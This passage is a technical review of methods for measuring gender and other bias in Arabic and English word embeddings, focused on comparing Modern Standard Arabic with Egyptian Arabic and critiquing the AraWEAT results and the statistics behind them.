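*AraWEAT* uses the Embedding Coherence Test with the roles reversed. It averages the mathematics words and the arts words, ranks the male and female words by closeness to each average, and correlates the two rankings. The correlation can be low for reasons unrelated to gender. Suppose the order is *he*, *she*, *son*, *daughter* for mathematics and *son*, *daughter*, *he*, *she* for the arts. The correlation is −0.6, which counts as strong bias, although each male word is just above its female counterpart in both rankings. The rankings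 differ because mathematics is closer to the pronouns and the arts are closer to the family words.

The Bias Analogy Test counts how often the vectors complete an analogy in the stereotyped way. Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in their paper on *DebIE*, a software platform for measuring and reducing bias. For *mathematics*, *poetry*, *he* and *she*, the program first computes *mathematics* − *poetry* + *she*. The result counts as biased if it is closer to *he* than to another female word, such as *her*. The program then computes *he* − *mathematics* + *poetry* and checks whether the result is closer to *she* than to another male word. It repeats this for every combination of words, or 4,096 combinations when each list has eight words. The score is the share of biased results, so a higher score means more bias.

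Unbiased vectors should probably score below 0.5, because the first calculation starts from *she*, whose closest neighbours are often other female words. How far below depends on how tightly the male and female words group together, which can differ between a standard and a dialect embedding.

The clustering test comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which tested whether methods for removing gender bias work. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the Google News vectors, leaving out words such as *mother* that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm (k-means) then sorted the words into two groups using only their vectors. The groups matched the words' gender bias with 99.9% accuracy. After a debiasing method had removed the gender direction, the accuracy was still 92.5%, so most of the bias remained in the words' similarities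 to one another.

*AraWEAT* applies the same algorithm to the target lists and interprets higher accuracy as more implicit bias. This is much harder to justify for mathematics and the arts. *Algebra* and *geometry* are related in meaning, as are *poetry* and *novel*, so good vectors should separate the lists even if the vectors contain no gender stereotypes. Higher accuracy in one corpus may simply mean better vectors. Sorting 16 words by coin toss would score about 60% on average rather than 50%, because the clusters are unlabeled and the program counts whichever matching gives the better result.

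| Test | Range | More bias | What else changes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | about −2 to 2 | further from 0 | noise, variation within each list |
| Embedding Coherence Test | −1 to 1 | lower | any other difference in how the two sets relate to the ranked words |
| Bias Analogy Test | 0 to 1 | higher | how tightly the male and female words group together |
| Clustering test | 0.5 to 1 | higher | differences of topic, quality of the vectors |

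### Choosing words for a dialect

Most lists for other languages are translations of the English ones. *AraWEAT* translated the English lists with Google Translate, had a native speaker check and correct them, and used the same Standard Arabic words for Egyptian. Translation keeps the concepts the same, so a difference in scores can't come from testing different concepts, such as mathematics in one corpus and engineering in the other.

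But people may not use the translated word in everyday writing. Egyptians usually call a man *ragil* and a woman *sitt*, where the standard words are *rajul* and *imra'a*. Someone who writes *rajul* on an Egyptian forum may be quoting a newspaper or a religious text. The vector for *rajul* then mostly reflects the formal part of the corpus, and the test will tend to understate how much the dialect differs from the standard.

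The alternative is to collect words from speakers or from the dialect corpus. These words are natural, but the two corpora then have different lists, which may cause any difference in measured bias. A reasonable compromise is to fix the concepts in advance and ask several speakers for the everyday word for each. The researcher can then test the dialect vectors twice, once with the standard words and once with the everyday ones. If the dialect seems less biased than the standard language with one list and more biased with the other, the result depends on the choice of words and is weak evidence about the texts.

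*DiaLex* (Abdul-Mageed, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2021) already provides some of the gender word lists. It contains word pairs in Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Syrian and Tunisian Arabic, including pairs of male and female words. Its purpose is to test the quality of dialect embeddings, which is also useful here. If the Egyptian vectors can't match male words with their female counterparts, a low stereotype score from those vectors means very little.

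Researchers also need to check every word on a list for other meanings, which may be common in one corpus and rare in the other. *Hisab*, one of the mathematics words in *AraWEAT*, means "calculation" but also "account", and on Twitter it often refers to a user's account. The word for "male" on the same lists is spelled the same as *dhikr*, the remembrance of God, because written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels. The dialect word *sitt* ("woman") is likewise spelled like the word for "six".

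Adding every spelling variant to the list gives extra weight to words with many spellings, and it can make a result look significant when it isn't. If each of the four words in the worked example had two spellings with identical scores, the test would have four entries a side and 70 splits, and p would fall from 0.17 to 0.014 with no new evidence. It is safer to average the vectors of a word's spellings, weighted by how often each occurs, and count the result as one word. Researchers can also unify the spelling before training, but they then can't detect any differences between the people who use each form.

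The next step is to count how often each word occurs in each corpus. Only a count shows whether a word occurred there, because fastText can construct a vector for a spelling that was not in its training data. *AraWEAT* dropped a test about mental and physical illness because the embeddings contained less than 20% of the test's vocabulary. Caliskan and colleagues deleted missing words and removed the same number at random from the opposite list, because the permutation test needs lists of equal length. In a comparison of two corpora, a word missing from one should be removed from both, so that both scores come from the same test.

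Requiring a minimum count for each word is better than requiring only that it appear. The African American English tweets of Blodgett and colleagues contain about seven million words, so a word that occurs once per million words appears only about seven times. *Algebra* may well be that rare in casual tweets, and its vector would then be mostly noise. Rare words can also distort the scores systematically, which is called a frequency artefact.

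### Grammatical gender

In Arabic, as in Spanish and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for things. Adjectives and verbs change form to agree with it, so feminine nouns share many neighbouring words with *woman* and *girl*, and masculine nouns with *man* and *boy*. The vectors reflect this overlap, which comes from grammar and not from stereotypes.

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word2vec on the subtitles of the same films and television programmes in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, with under three million words per language. In English and Dutch, where nouns aren't masculine or feminine, career words were significantly closer to male words than family words were, with average effect sizes of 1.6 and 1.0. The difference wasn't significant in German and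 Spanish.

They then tested nouns for objects with opposite genders in German and Spanish, such as *sun* and *moon*. The masculine nouns were closer to the male words and the feminine nouns to the female words, with an effect size of 1.9 in both languages, almost the maximum. Grammatical gender also interfered with the stereotype test. The difference between career and family nouns disappeared when they compared only masculine nouns, but it was 1.1 among feminine nouns in German.

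Five of the eight words in *AraWEAT*'s printed mathematics list take feminine agreement, including those for geometry and equations, compared with three of the eight arts words. Given these results, grammar alone would push mathematics towards the female words, against the stereotype, and could cancel out part of a real bias. This affects both standard and dialect vectors, but may not affect them equally, because agreement rules differ somewhat between the two varieties. A better list would have the same number of masculine and feminine nouns for each subject.

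Another solution is to lemmatise the corpus before training, which means reducing every word to its dictionary form. When McCurdy and Serbetçi did this, the grammatical associations almost disappeared. But the career and family bias also shrank in English, which has no grammatical gender, probably because their procedure also turned *she* into *he* and so erased much of the evidence for a real stereotype. Lemmatisation is even riskier in a comparison with dialect. Software written for Modern Standard Arabic will miss many Egyptian forms, so it would remove more gender from the standard corpus than from the Egyptian one and create a difference between them.

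Words for people usually have two forms, such as the Spanish *enfermero* and *enfermera* for a male and a female nurse. A list with only the masculine forms would make every occupation look male. *AraWEAT* includes both forms where they exist, so *engineer* appears in the masculine and the feminine. This prevents the most obvious error, but the two forms cancel each other out only if their scores are equally far from zero.

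Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, turned this imbalance into a measure of bias. They argue that it isn't a stereotype for *enfermera* to be close to female words, since the word means a female nurse. What matters is whether the feminine form leans further to the female side than the masculine form leans to the male side. For each occupation, the bias is

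b(w) = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

If the masculine form scores 0.20 and the feminine form −0.30, the bias is 0.10. For a whole list, they add up the masculine and feminine scores separately and compare the totals. The result was 3.69 for 58 Spanish occupations and 2.34 for 23 French ones, both highly significant. The longer list inflates the Spanish figure. Per occupation, the imbalance is about 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French. In their Spanish examples, the feminine forms were further from neutral.

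Unlike the original, this modified test shows whether the language treats the male and female forms of a job symmetrically, not whether nursing as a whole is more female than engineering. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the clustering test doesn't transfer directly to languages with grammatical gender, because masculine and feminine words may form separate groups for purely grammatical reasons.

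### How much the words matter

Even careful researchers choose different words for the same concept. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed lists from psychology and other social sciences. The reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list.

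Some lists already contained the associations they were supposed to measure. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so it would be close to female words in any corpus. A list of unpleasant words included *cancer*, which some groups may mention more often for medical reasons. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a prejudice about weight and age into the test.

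To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno compared reader reviews of romance novels with reviews of history books and biographies. They used six lists of female words from earlier studies to test whether words for women were closer to unpleasant words in one genre than in the other. All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which study's list they used.

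Like a comparison of standard and dialect text, this experiment measures one stereotype in two corpora. It shows that a word list can work well in one corpus and badly in the other. One of the six lists consisted largely of words such as *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*, which bring in stereotypes about jobs and social class as well as gender.

The permutation test doesn't protect against this, because it only rearranges the words on the list. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that WEAT hides much of the variation between words by averaging before it computes the standard deviation. In their simulations, single cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, but a word's score, which combines 16 of them, has a standard deviation of only 0.04. An effect size of 1 can therefore correspond to a difference of just 0.04 between the average scores, half the standard deviation of a single cosine.

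They recommend adding control words, both neutral words and ordinary descriptions of people that aren't part of any stereotype. In vectors trained on Reddit posts, the words closest to *muslim* were mostly from stereotypes about Muslims, but words from stereotypes about other religions were also closer to it than the neutral words were. The words closest to *priest* were ordinary descriptions of people. Without the controls, a researcher could mistake closeness to any word about people for prejudice. In a dialect study, the controls would show whether *mathematics* is unusually close to the male words or whether most nouns in the corpus are just as close.

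Antoniak and Mimno recommend testing several lists for the same concept, tracing where each one came from and publishing every word. For a dialect comparison, this means running at least two or three independently written lists on both corpora. A difference between the corpora that appears with only one list is weak evidence.

### Comparing two corpora

Researchers often test each corpus separately and then compare which results are significant. But Egyptian text isn't necessarily more biased just because the Egyptian vectors show a significant bias and the Standard Arabic vectors don't. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) gives the example of two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significantly different from zero and the second isn't. But the difference between them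 is 15, with a standard error of 14, which could easily be chance.

Even a large gap between p-values can be misleading. Gelman (2019) points out in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* that two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 by chance. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but the difference between the two results is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

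The same happens with WEAT. Suppose the effect size for mathematics and the arts is 1.0 in the Egyptian vectors and 0.6 in the Standard Arabic ones, with eight words a side. The p-values are about 0.02 and 0.12, so only the Egyptian result is significant. But if chance affected the two scores independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 each, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a difference of 0.4 would be unremarkable.

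A better method is to test the difference itself. *SWEAT* (Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues, 2021) adapts WEAT to do this. It scores each word in one list of topic words in both embeddings, then subtracts one corpus's total from the other's. A permutation test gives a single p-value for the difference.

They tried it on pairs of Reddit forums with known disagreements, and it found those disagreements and no others. Words about capitalism were significantly more positive on a forum for anarcho-capitalists than on one about frugal living (effect size 1.31, p = 0.005), but words about parenting didn't differ significantly between the two (−0.64, p = 0.15). A forum for people who don't want children and one for expectant parents differed significantly on parenting (−1.29, p = 0.008) but not on capitalism.

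The method assumes that the attribute words mean the same thing in both corpora. Bianchi and colleagues align the two embeddings and keep only words whose nearest counterpart in the other embedding is the same word, in both directions. They also keep only words that occur more than about 100 times per million. A Standard Arabic word for "man" that Egyptians use only in formal contexts might fail the first check, and many words for school subjects would fail the second if a researcher also applied it to the target words.

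The comparison for mathematics and the arts needs one more step because there are two topics. The researcher can divide the scores in each embedding by their standard deviation to put them on the same scale, then subtract each word's score in the standard-language embedding from its score in the dialect embedding. The usual permutation test then shows whether the mathematics words changed more than the arts words. Comparing each word with itself removes some of the variation between words, so this test can detect smaller differences than a comparison of two separate effect sizes.

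Shuffling words does not account for chance in the choice of texts, since a few hundred different forum threads might have given different vectors. Antoniak and Mimno dealt with this by drawing 20 random samples of documents from each of their corpora and training a new embedding on each sample. If a researcher does the same with the standard and dialect corpora, the spread of the 20 differences shows how much the result depends on which documents were included.

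## The direct test: Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic

The only direct comparison of standard and dialect vectors comes from *AraWEAT*, a broad survey of Arabic vectors by Anne Lauscher and three colleagues at the University of Mannheim. The survey also covers training programs, vector lengths, text sources and changes over time, and the dialect comparison takes up two rows of its main results table. From these rows, Lauscher and her colleagues conclude that bias seems "slightly more pronounced" in Egyptian than in Modern Standard Arabic, though their introduction omits the word "slightly".

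### Vectors, tests and word lists

Lauscher and colleagues used two ready-made sets of fastText vectors, one for each variety. Both were trained on Wikipedia and web pages that a program had sorted by language, so how well each set represents its variety depends on how accurately the program labeled the text.

The study took its tests from the ten English ones of Caliskan and colleagues, leaving out the illness test and five tests that use personal names, which are hard to translate. Two of the remaining four compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, using pleasant and unpleasant words. The other two compare mathematics with the arts and science with the arts, using male and female words. The study therefore has no results on ethnicity, religion, class or region. Leaving out the names also removed the test of career and family, which had shown the strongest gender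 stereotype in English.

They scored each test with WEAT, the Embedding Coherence Test, the Bias Analogy Test and the clustering test. They added the last three because earlier research suggested that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Lauscher and colleagues decided against translating the lists into dialect. They write that the dialect word differed from the standard one in only a "negligible fraction" of cases, and that even then Arabic speakers also use the standard word, though possibly less often.

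This is plausible for school subjects and other formal vocabulary. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, gives the sentence "I do not agree with the minister's view" in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and the three versions differ only in the word for "not".

It is much less plausible for the gender words. The printed lists contain seven male and seven female words, and Egyptians normally use a different word for at least six of the 14: *ragil* for *rajul* (man), *walad* for *sabi* (boy), *akh* for *shaqiq* (brother), *sittat* for *nisa'* (women), and *bint* for both *fatat* (girl) and *ibna* (daughter). *Walad*, *akh* and *bint* are also ordinary words in the standard language, so lists that included them would have suited both varieties.

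The pleasant and unpleasant words may have the same problem. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues collected Egyptian words such as *wihish* for "bad", which is *sayyi'* in the standard, and *'ayyat* for "cried", which is *baka*. They deliberately chose words that differ from the standard, so their list doesn't show how common such differences are.

Lauscher and colleagues don't report how many words from each list they found in each set of vectors. The fastText file they link to is a plain list of words and vectors, so it has no vector for a word that isn't in the file. If some flowers or weapons were missing from the Egyptian set, the two scores for that test come from partly different words.

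### Results for the fastText vectors

Each cell in the table below gives the result for Modern Standard Arabic first and Egyptian second. A dagger marks a WEAT effect size or a correlation that isn't significant at the 5% level. *AraWEAT* gives no significance levels for the last two columns.

| Test | WEAT effect size | Embedding Coherence Test | Bias Analogy Test | Clustering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
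| Flowers and insects (pleasant, unpleasant) | 0.85 / 1.17 | 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.95 |
| Instruments and weapons (pleasant, unpleasant) | 0.51† / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Mathematics and arts (male, female) | −0.15† / 0.65† | 0.17† / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Science and arts (male, female) | 0.05† / 0.09† | 0.02† / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
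| More bias | further from 0 | lower | higher | higher |

The Egyptian vectors look more biased in 14 of the 16 comparisons, so "slightly more pronounced" is a fair description of the table. But this is much weaker evidence than 14 heads in 16 coin tosses, because the four measures use the same two sets of vectors and largely the same words. A chance difference that raises one score will often raise others.

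All three significant WEAT results concern flowers or weapons. A preference for flowers over insects isn't a prejudice against any group of people, and a high score mainly shows that the vectors have picked up an ordinary association. The preference isn't universal either. Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues ran WEAT in 24 languages for *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) and found that results from a model trained only on Thai significantly contradicted it. Some insects are a delicacy in Thailand, but the Thai speaker they consulted didn't connect eating insects with liking or disliking them.

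The effect size for instruments and weapons is significant in Egyptian Arabic but not in Modern Standard Arabic, which doesn't mean that the difference between the two is significant. The original English lists have 25 instruments and 25 weapons. If the vectors included all of them, random splits of the words would give effect sizes with a standard deviation of about √(2/25), or 0.28. If chance affected the two varieties independently, the difference between their effect sizes would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The observed difference is 0.46 for instruments and weapons and 0.32 for flowers and insects, so both could easily be due to chance. Missing words would increase the variation expected by chance, making these differences even weaker evidence that the varieties differ.

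The mathematics test has the largest difference in WEAT effect size between the two varieties, 0.80. With eight words on each side, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.7, so this difference too is within the range expected by chance. The science test uses nearly the same arts words, yet its effect size is practically the same in both varieties, which also counts against a general difference in stereotypes about academic subjects.

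*AraWEAT* doesn't test any of these differences directly. A test comparing each word with itself across the two sets might detect a difference that these rough calculations miss. The word lists and vectors are public, so another researcher could run that test.

On the Embedding Coherence Test, the gender results are the opposite of the overall conclusion. The correlation is higher in Egyptian for both mathematics and science, which means less bias. The daggers are easy to misread because a correlation near zero counts as strong bias on this test. The correlations of 0.17 and 0.02 in Modern Standard Arabic aren't significantly different from zero, so mathematics and science rank the gender words in a different order from the arts. But each correlation depends on only about 14 words. By the usual approximation for comparing two correlations, the difference between Egyptian and Modern Standard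 Arabic is about one standard error for mathematics and 1.7 for science, so this isn't firm evidence that Egyptian is less biased either.

The clustering results on the gender tests, 0.56 and 0.60, are even less informative, since they are no better than chance and differ by less than one word. These two sets of vectors don't support the statement by Lauscher and colleagues that most of the Arabic vectors they tested contain implicit gender bias. The analogy scores for the gender tests differ by only 0.01 and 0.03.

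### How much the scores vary within standard Arabic

Some other results in *AraWEAT* show how much the scores change even when the dialect stays the same. Lauscher and colleagues tested four versions of the AraVec skip-gram vectors, all trained on the Arabic Wikipedia. The versions differ only in vector length (100 or 300 numbers) and in whether common phrases have their own vectors.

| Test | Difference between standard and Egyptian | Range across the four Wikipedia versions |
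|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Science and arts | 0.04 | 0.63 |

A range across four versions will usually be wider than a difference between two, and the two fastText sets have the same vector length, so vector length didn't cause the dialect differences. But if technical choices alone can change an effect size by half a point, a dialect difference of 0.3 or 0.5 needs better support than one pair of numbers. Even the difference for mathematics isn't exceptional, since the effect size for mathematics ranged from 0.08 to 0.97 in vectors that Lauscher and colleagues trained on a million sentences of news from different years.

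They measured the quality of the vectors they trained themselves but not of the ready-made ones, so it isn't clear how well the Egyptian vectors represent Egyptian words. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues tested a different model, trained on about 223 million Arabic tweets, with analogies between male and female words in Egyptian. The right answer came first in only 5% of cases and was among the top ten in 20%. The scores were low partly because they counted a question as wrong if the model lacked any of its words. Poor vectors usually have weaker associations, so poor quality alone wouldn't explain why Egyptian scored higher on WEAT, but it makes all the Egyptian scores less reliable.

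### Wikipedia and Twitter

*AraWEAT* also compares Wikipedia with tweets, using vectors from *AraVec*. Soliman, Eisa and El-Beltagy trained these skip-gram and CBOW vectors on 66.9 million tweets and, separately, on 1.8 million documents from the Arabic Wikipedia. The Twitter vectors cover about 1.5 million words and phrases, and the Wikipedia vectors about 660,000. The tweets mix standard Arabic with various dialects, and dialect is only one of the differences between the two sources.

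These are the WEAT effect sizes, again with a dagger for results that aren't significant:

| Test | Skip-gram, Wikipedia | Skip-gram, Twitter | CBOW, Wikipedia | CBOW, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 0.27† | 1.21 | 0.43† | 1.00 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.22† | 0.38† | 0.57† | 0.41† |
| Science and arts | 0.13† | −0.98† | −0.38† | −0.49† |

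Lauscher and colleagues conclude that vectors from user-generated text are on average no more biased than those from Wikipedia. They had expected the opposite, although *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) had already found less bias in social media vectors for other languages. The WEAT averages support their conclusion if positive and negative scores can cancel out. With skip-gram, the average is 0.40 for Wikipedia and 0.37 for Twitter, and with CBOW it is 0.46 for both. With absolute scores, the skip-gram average for Twitter rises to 0.86, more than twice that for Wikipedia, while the CBOW averages remain close (0.65 and 0.71).

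Most of that increase comes from the score of −0.98 for science, which means the arts are closer to the male words than science is. A negative score can never be significant under WEAT's one-sided test, so the dagger doesn't mean the effect is small. In a two-sided test, the score would be close to the 5% level. Grammar may explain part of the score, because the words for physics, chemistry, technology and experiment, all on the English science list, are feminine in Arabic.

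The other three measures give a more consistent picture of gender. Each cell has Wikipedia first and Twitter second.

| Test and training method | Embedding Coherence Test | Bias Analogy Test | Clustering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, skip-gram | −0.60 / 0.05† | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mathematics and arts, CBOW | −0.35† / 0.48† | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Science and arts, skip-gram | −0.53† / 0.50† | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
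| Science and arts, CBOW | 0.26† / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.76 |

Twitter looks less biased than Wikipedia in 11 of these 12 comparisons. On the Embedding Coherence Test, the Egyptian or Twitter vectors show less gender bias than their standard counterparts in all six comparisons, counting the fastText results. This is the study's most consistent gender result, and it contradicts the idea that colloquial text is more sexist.

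The high correlation may have little to do with gender, though, because the correlation is also high when the average mathematics and arts vectors are almost the same. An encyclopedia discusses algebra and sculpture in very different terms, while people on Twitter may mention both mainly as things they have to study. The skip-gram clustering scores fit this explanation, since the algorithm separated mathematics from the arts with 88% accuracy in the Wikipedia vectors and only 70% in the Twitter ones.

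The Twitter results also suggest why the Egyptian embeddings scored 0.32 higher than the standard ones for flowers. Flowers are much more strongly associated with pleasant words on Twitter than on Wikipedia, by 0.94 with skip-gram and 0.57 with CBOW. This may be because people on social media mention flowers in compliments, such as comparing a friend to a rose, while an encyclopedia describes their petals and habitats. If the Egyptian fastText corpus contains somewhat more conversation than the standard one, that alone could produce the higher score for flowers. It wouldn't explain the higher score for instruments and weapons, because Twitter scored lower than Wikipedia on that test with both training methods.

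### Later studies of Arabic vectors

In *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, the main later study of static Arabic vectors, Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025) found strong gender stereotypes in the standard language, where *AraWEAT* had found almost none. They trained CBOW vectors on the Arabic Wikipedia, on news from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, on Moroccan news and on two Lebanese newspaper archives. They replaced ambiguous words in the translated lists, dropping, for example, *shi'r* (poetry), which is normally spelled the same as the word for "hair". They also restored the career and family test, using common Arabic names such as Mohammed and Fatima.

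| Test | Wikipedia | News from the Emirates and Egypt | Moroccan news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Science and arts | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

All nine effect sizes are significant. The first column is the most useful for judging the Egyptian comparison, because AraVec's CBOW vectors also come from the Arabic Wikipedia. They scored 0.57 for mathematics and −0.38 for science. The two studies used copies of Wikipedia from different years and prepared the text differently, so the word lists aren't the only possible cause of the differences between them. But the difference for science is 1.57, almost twice the largest difference between Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic, even though the language variety, encyclopedia and training method were the same.

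Grammatical gender may be part of the reason. The *AraWEAT* lists have more feminine words for mathematics than for the arts, which works against the stereotype. In the lists of Mourad and colleagues, five of the nine mathematics words and five of the eight arts words take feminine agreement, so grammar should have much less influence on the difference between mathematics and the arts. They also trained a classifier to tell masculine nouns from feminine ones and removed the direction it found from all the vectors. No effect size in the table changed by more than 0.08, which they take as evidence that the stereotypes don't come from grammar. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Gonen and Goldberg showed that removing one direction can leave most of the gender information in place.

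Arabic has two common words for a doctor, the formal *tabib* and the more conversational *duktur*, each with a masculine and a feminine form. In news from the Emirates and Egypt, Mourad and colleagues found that *tabib* was associated more with women and *duktur* more with men. A researcher who tested *tabib* in a standard corpus and *duktur* in an Egyptian one could therefore find opposite stereotypes about doctors and mistake this for a difference between standard and Egyptian Arabic, even though both stereotypes appear in standard Arabic news.

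Mourad and colleagues didn't use a dialect corpus, but they suggest social media as a source for future work. Their Egyptian news is in the standard language, so it reflects Egyptian journalism rather than colloquial Egyptian. Researchers, doctors and professors were more strongly associated with women in the Moroccan news than in the other sources. Standard Arabic texts from different countries can evidently contain different stereotypes, and any comparison of "Egyptian" with "standard" text needs to allow for this.

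*Quantifying Gender and Political Bias in Arabic Word Embeddings*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, uses CBOW vectors trained on Wikipedia, two Lebanese newspapers and Twitter, which is closer to everyday language. It examines how male and female words relate to categories such as strength, family and money in the Twitter and Wikipedia vectors, and reports some stereotypes, including links between women and domestic work and between men and business. In the newspaper vectors, Israel is associated with occupation and violence, and Palestinians with resistance. Like AraVec, these vectors can be used to compare sources, but not to compare Egyptian with Modern Standard Arabic.

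Mukherjee and colleagues treat Arabic as a single language, but their method would improve a new dialect study. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of the WEAT lists and added five words to each category. Across the 24 languages, the human translations produced larger effect sizes than the machine ones more often than not. In German, however, a gender bias that was significant with Google's translations was no longer significant with the full human lists. Lauscher and colleagues didn't add any local words, and their native speaker only checked the standard Arabic translations.

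As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the static-vector comparison for Egyptian Arabic, or a similar comparison for another Arabic dialect. Recent research on dialect has moved to contextual models. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) reports a higher bias score for Egyptian than for Modern Standard Arabic in one such model, and *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) examines how large language models treat less prestigious Arabic dialects.

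## Indirect tests: edited text against social media and slang

Several studies of English compare vectors trained on edited text with vectors trained on social media or slang. Tweets differ from encyclopedia articles in much more than dialect, so these studies are evidence about the medium rather than dialect. They still help interpret dialect comparisons. If switching from Wikipedia to Twitter within English can change an effect size by half a point or more, a change of that size between Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic may have nothing to do with dialect.

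### Encyclopedia articles, news and tweets

Before *AraWEAT*, Anne Lauscher worked with Goran Glavaš on *Are We Consistently Biased?*, which compares three kinds of English text. They ran all ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues on GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, a web crawl and tweets. These are the effect sizes, with a dagger for those that aren't significant at the 5% level:

| Test | Wikipedia | Web crawl | Tweets |
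|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| European and African American names (three tests) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Career and family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2† |
| Science and arts | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6† |
| Physical and mental illness | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7† |
| Names of older and younger people | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8† |

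The tweets score lower than Wikipedia on every test, with an average of 0.88 compared with 1.37. Lauscher and Glavaš had expected the opposite. A lack of editing can't fully explain the difference, because the web crawl also contains plenty of unedited text and scores slightly higher than Wikipedia (1.46).

The drop varies widely, from 1.4 points for mathematics and the arts to 0.6 for career and family and at most 0.2 for the tests with European and African American names. With eight words on each side, the difference between two corpora has a standard deviation of about 0.7 by chance alone, so among the gender tests only the drop for mathematics stands out. The ten tests also overlap, since six use pleasant and unpleasant words and two use the same arts words. The last four scores for tweets aren't significant, but three of them lie between 0.6 and 0.8, which is too high to show that the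 associations are absent.

Lauscher and Glavaš also ran several algorithms on Wikipedia text alone. CBOW, GloVe and fastText all gave scores between 1.75 and 1.83 for career and family, and between 1.16 and 1.30 for mathematics and the arts. On these two tests, the source of the text changed the score more than the algorithm did. On the tests with European and African American names, however, GloVe gave scores between 1.16 and 1.40, while CBOW and fastText gave slightly negative ones. Someone who compared CBOW vectors from Wikipedia with GloVe vectors from Twitter would conclude that Twitter text is far more biased against African Americans, even though the GloVe scores for this bias are slightly lower on Twitter than on Wikipedia.

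Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, used ready-made skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, 400 million tweets and biomedical articles. The biomedical vectors come in two versions, trained with windows of 2 and 30 words. To the usual three tests for gender, they added one that compares words for intelligence and appearance (*genius*, *pretty*) and one that compares words for strength and weakness (*leader*, *timid*).

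| Test | Google News | Twitter | Biomedical, window of 2 | Biomedical, window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.42† | 0.67† |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.02 | 0.65† | −1.40† | −1.20† |
| Science and arts | 1.25 | 0.74† | −0.98† | −0.37† |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98 | 0.37† | 0.18† | 0.36† |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89 | 0.20† | 0.48† | 0.72 |

The Google News embeddings show significant bias on all five tests, and the Twitter embeddings on only one. This count exaggerates the difference between the two sources. All five Twitter scores are in the stereotyped direction, and three of the four nonsignificant ones have p-values between 0.07 and 0.11. None of the five differences between the news and Twitter scores is larger than about 1.5 times the standard deviation expected by chance.

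In the biomedical columns, widening the training window raised the career and family score by more than a point. Chaloner and Maldonado suggest that unusual spellings weaken the associations in tweets. They don't report the windows used for the news and Twitter vectors, though, so part of the gap between those two could come from a training setting such as window size.

They also describe the biomedical vectors as the least biased, which is true only of bias in the expected direction. The score of −1.40 means that the arts words are much closer to the male words than the mathematics words are. Its one-sided p-value is 0.9996, so it would be highly significant in a two-sided test. The words on the arts list probably have other meanings in this corpus, since a *novel* treatment in a medical article is a new one. Tweets may have a milder form of the same problem, since *drama*, also on the arts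 list, often means a quarrel on Twitter.

To find stereotypes that the standard lists miss, Chaloner and Maldonado sorted each vocabulary into clusters of similar words and picked the most male and most female words in each cluster. Many of the Twitter words were hashtags, nicknames and misspellings. On these words, the average effect sizes were nearly the same, 1.87 for Twitter and 1.89 for Google News. But Chaloner and Maldonado had picked the words for their extreme gender scores and then tested those same scores, which would give large effect sizes in almost any vectors.

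Both studies found lower scores for tweets on every gender test, but the gap differed in size. On the career and family test, it was 0.6 in one study and 0.06 in the other. The Arabic Twitter vectors in *AraWEAT* fit this pattern less well, since their average WEAT score was about the same as that of the Wikipedia vectors.

### Books and conversation

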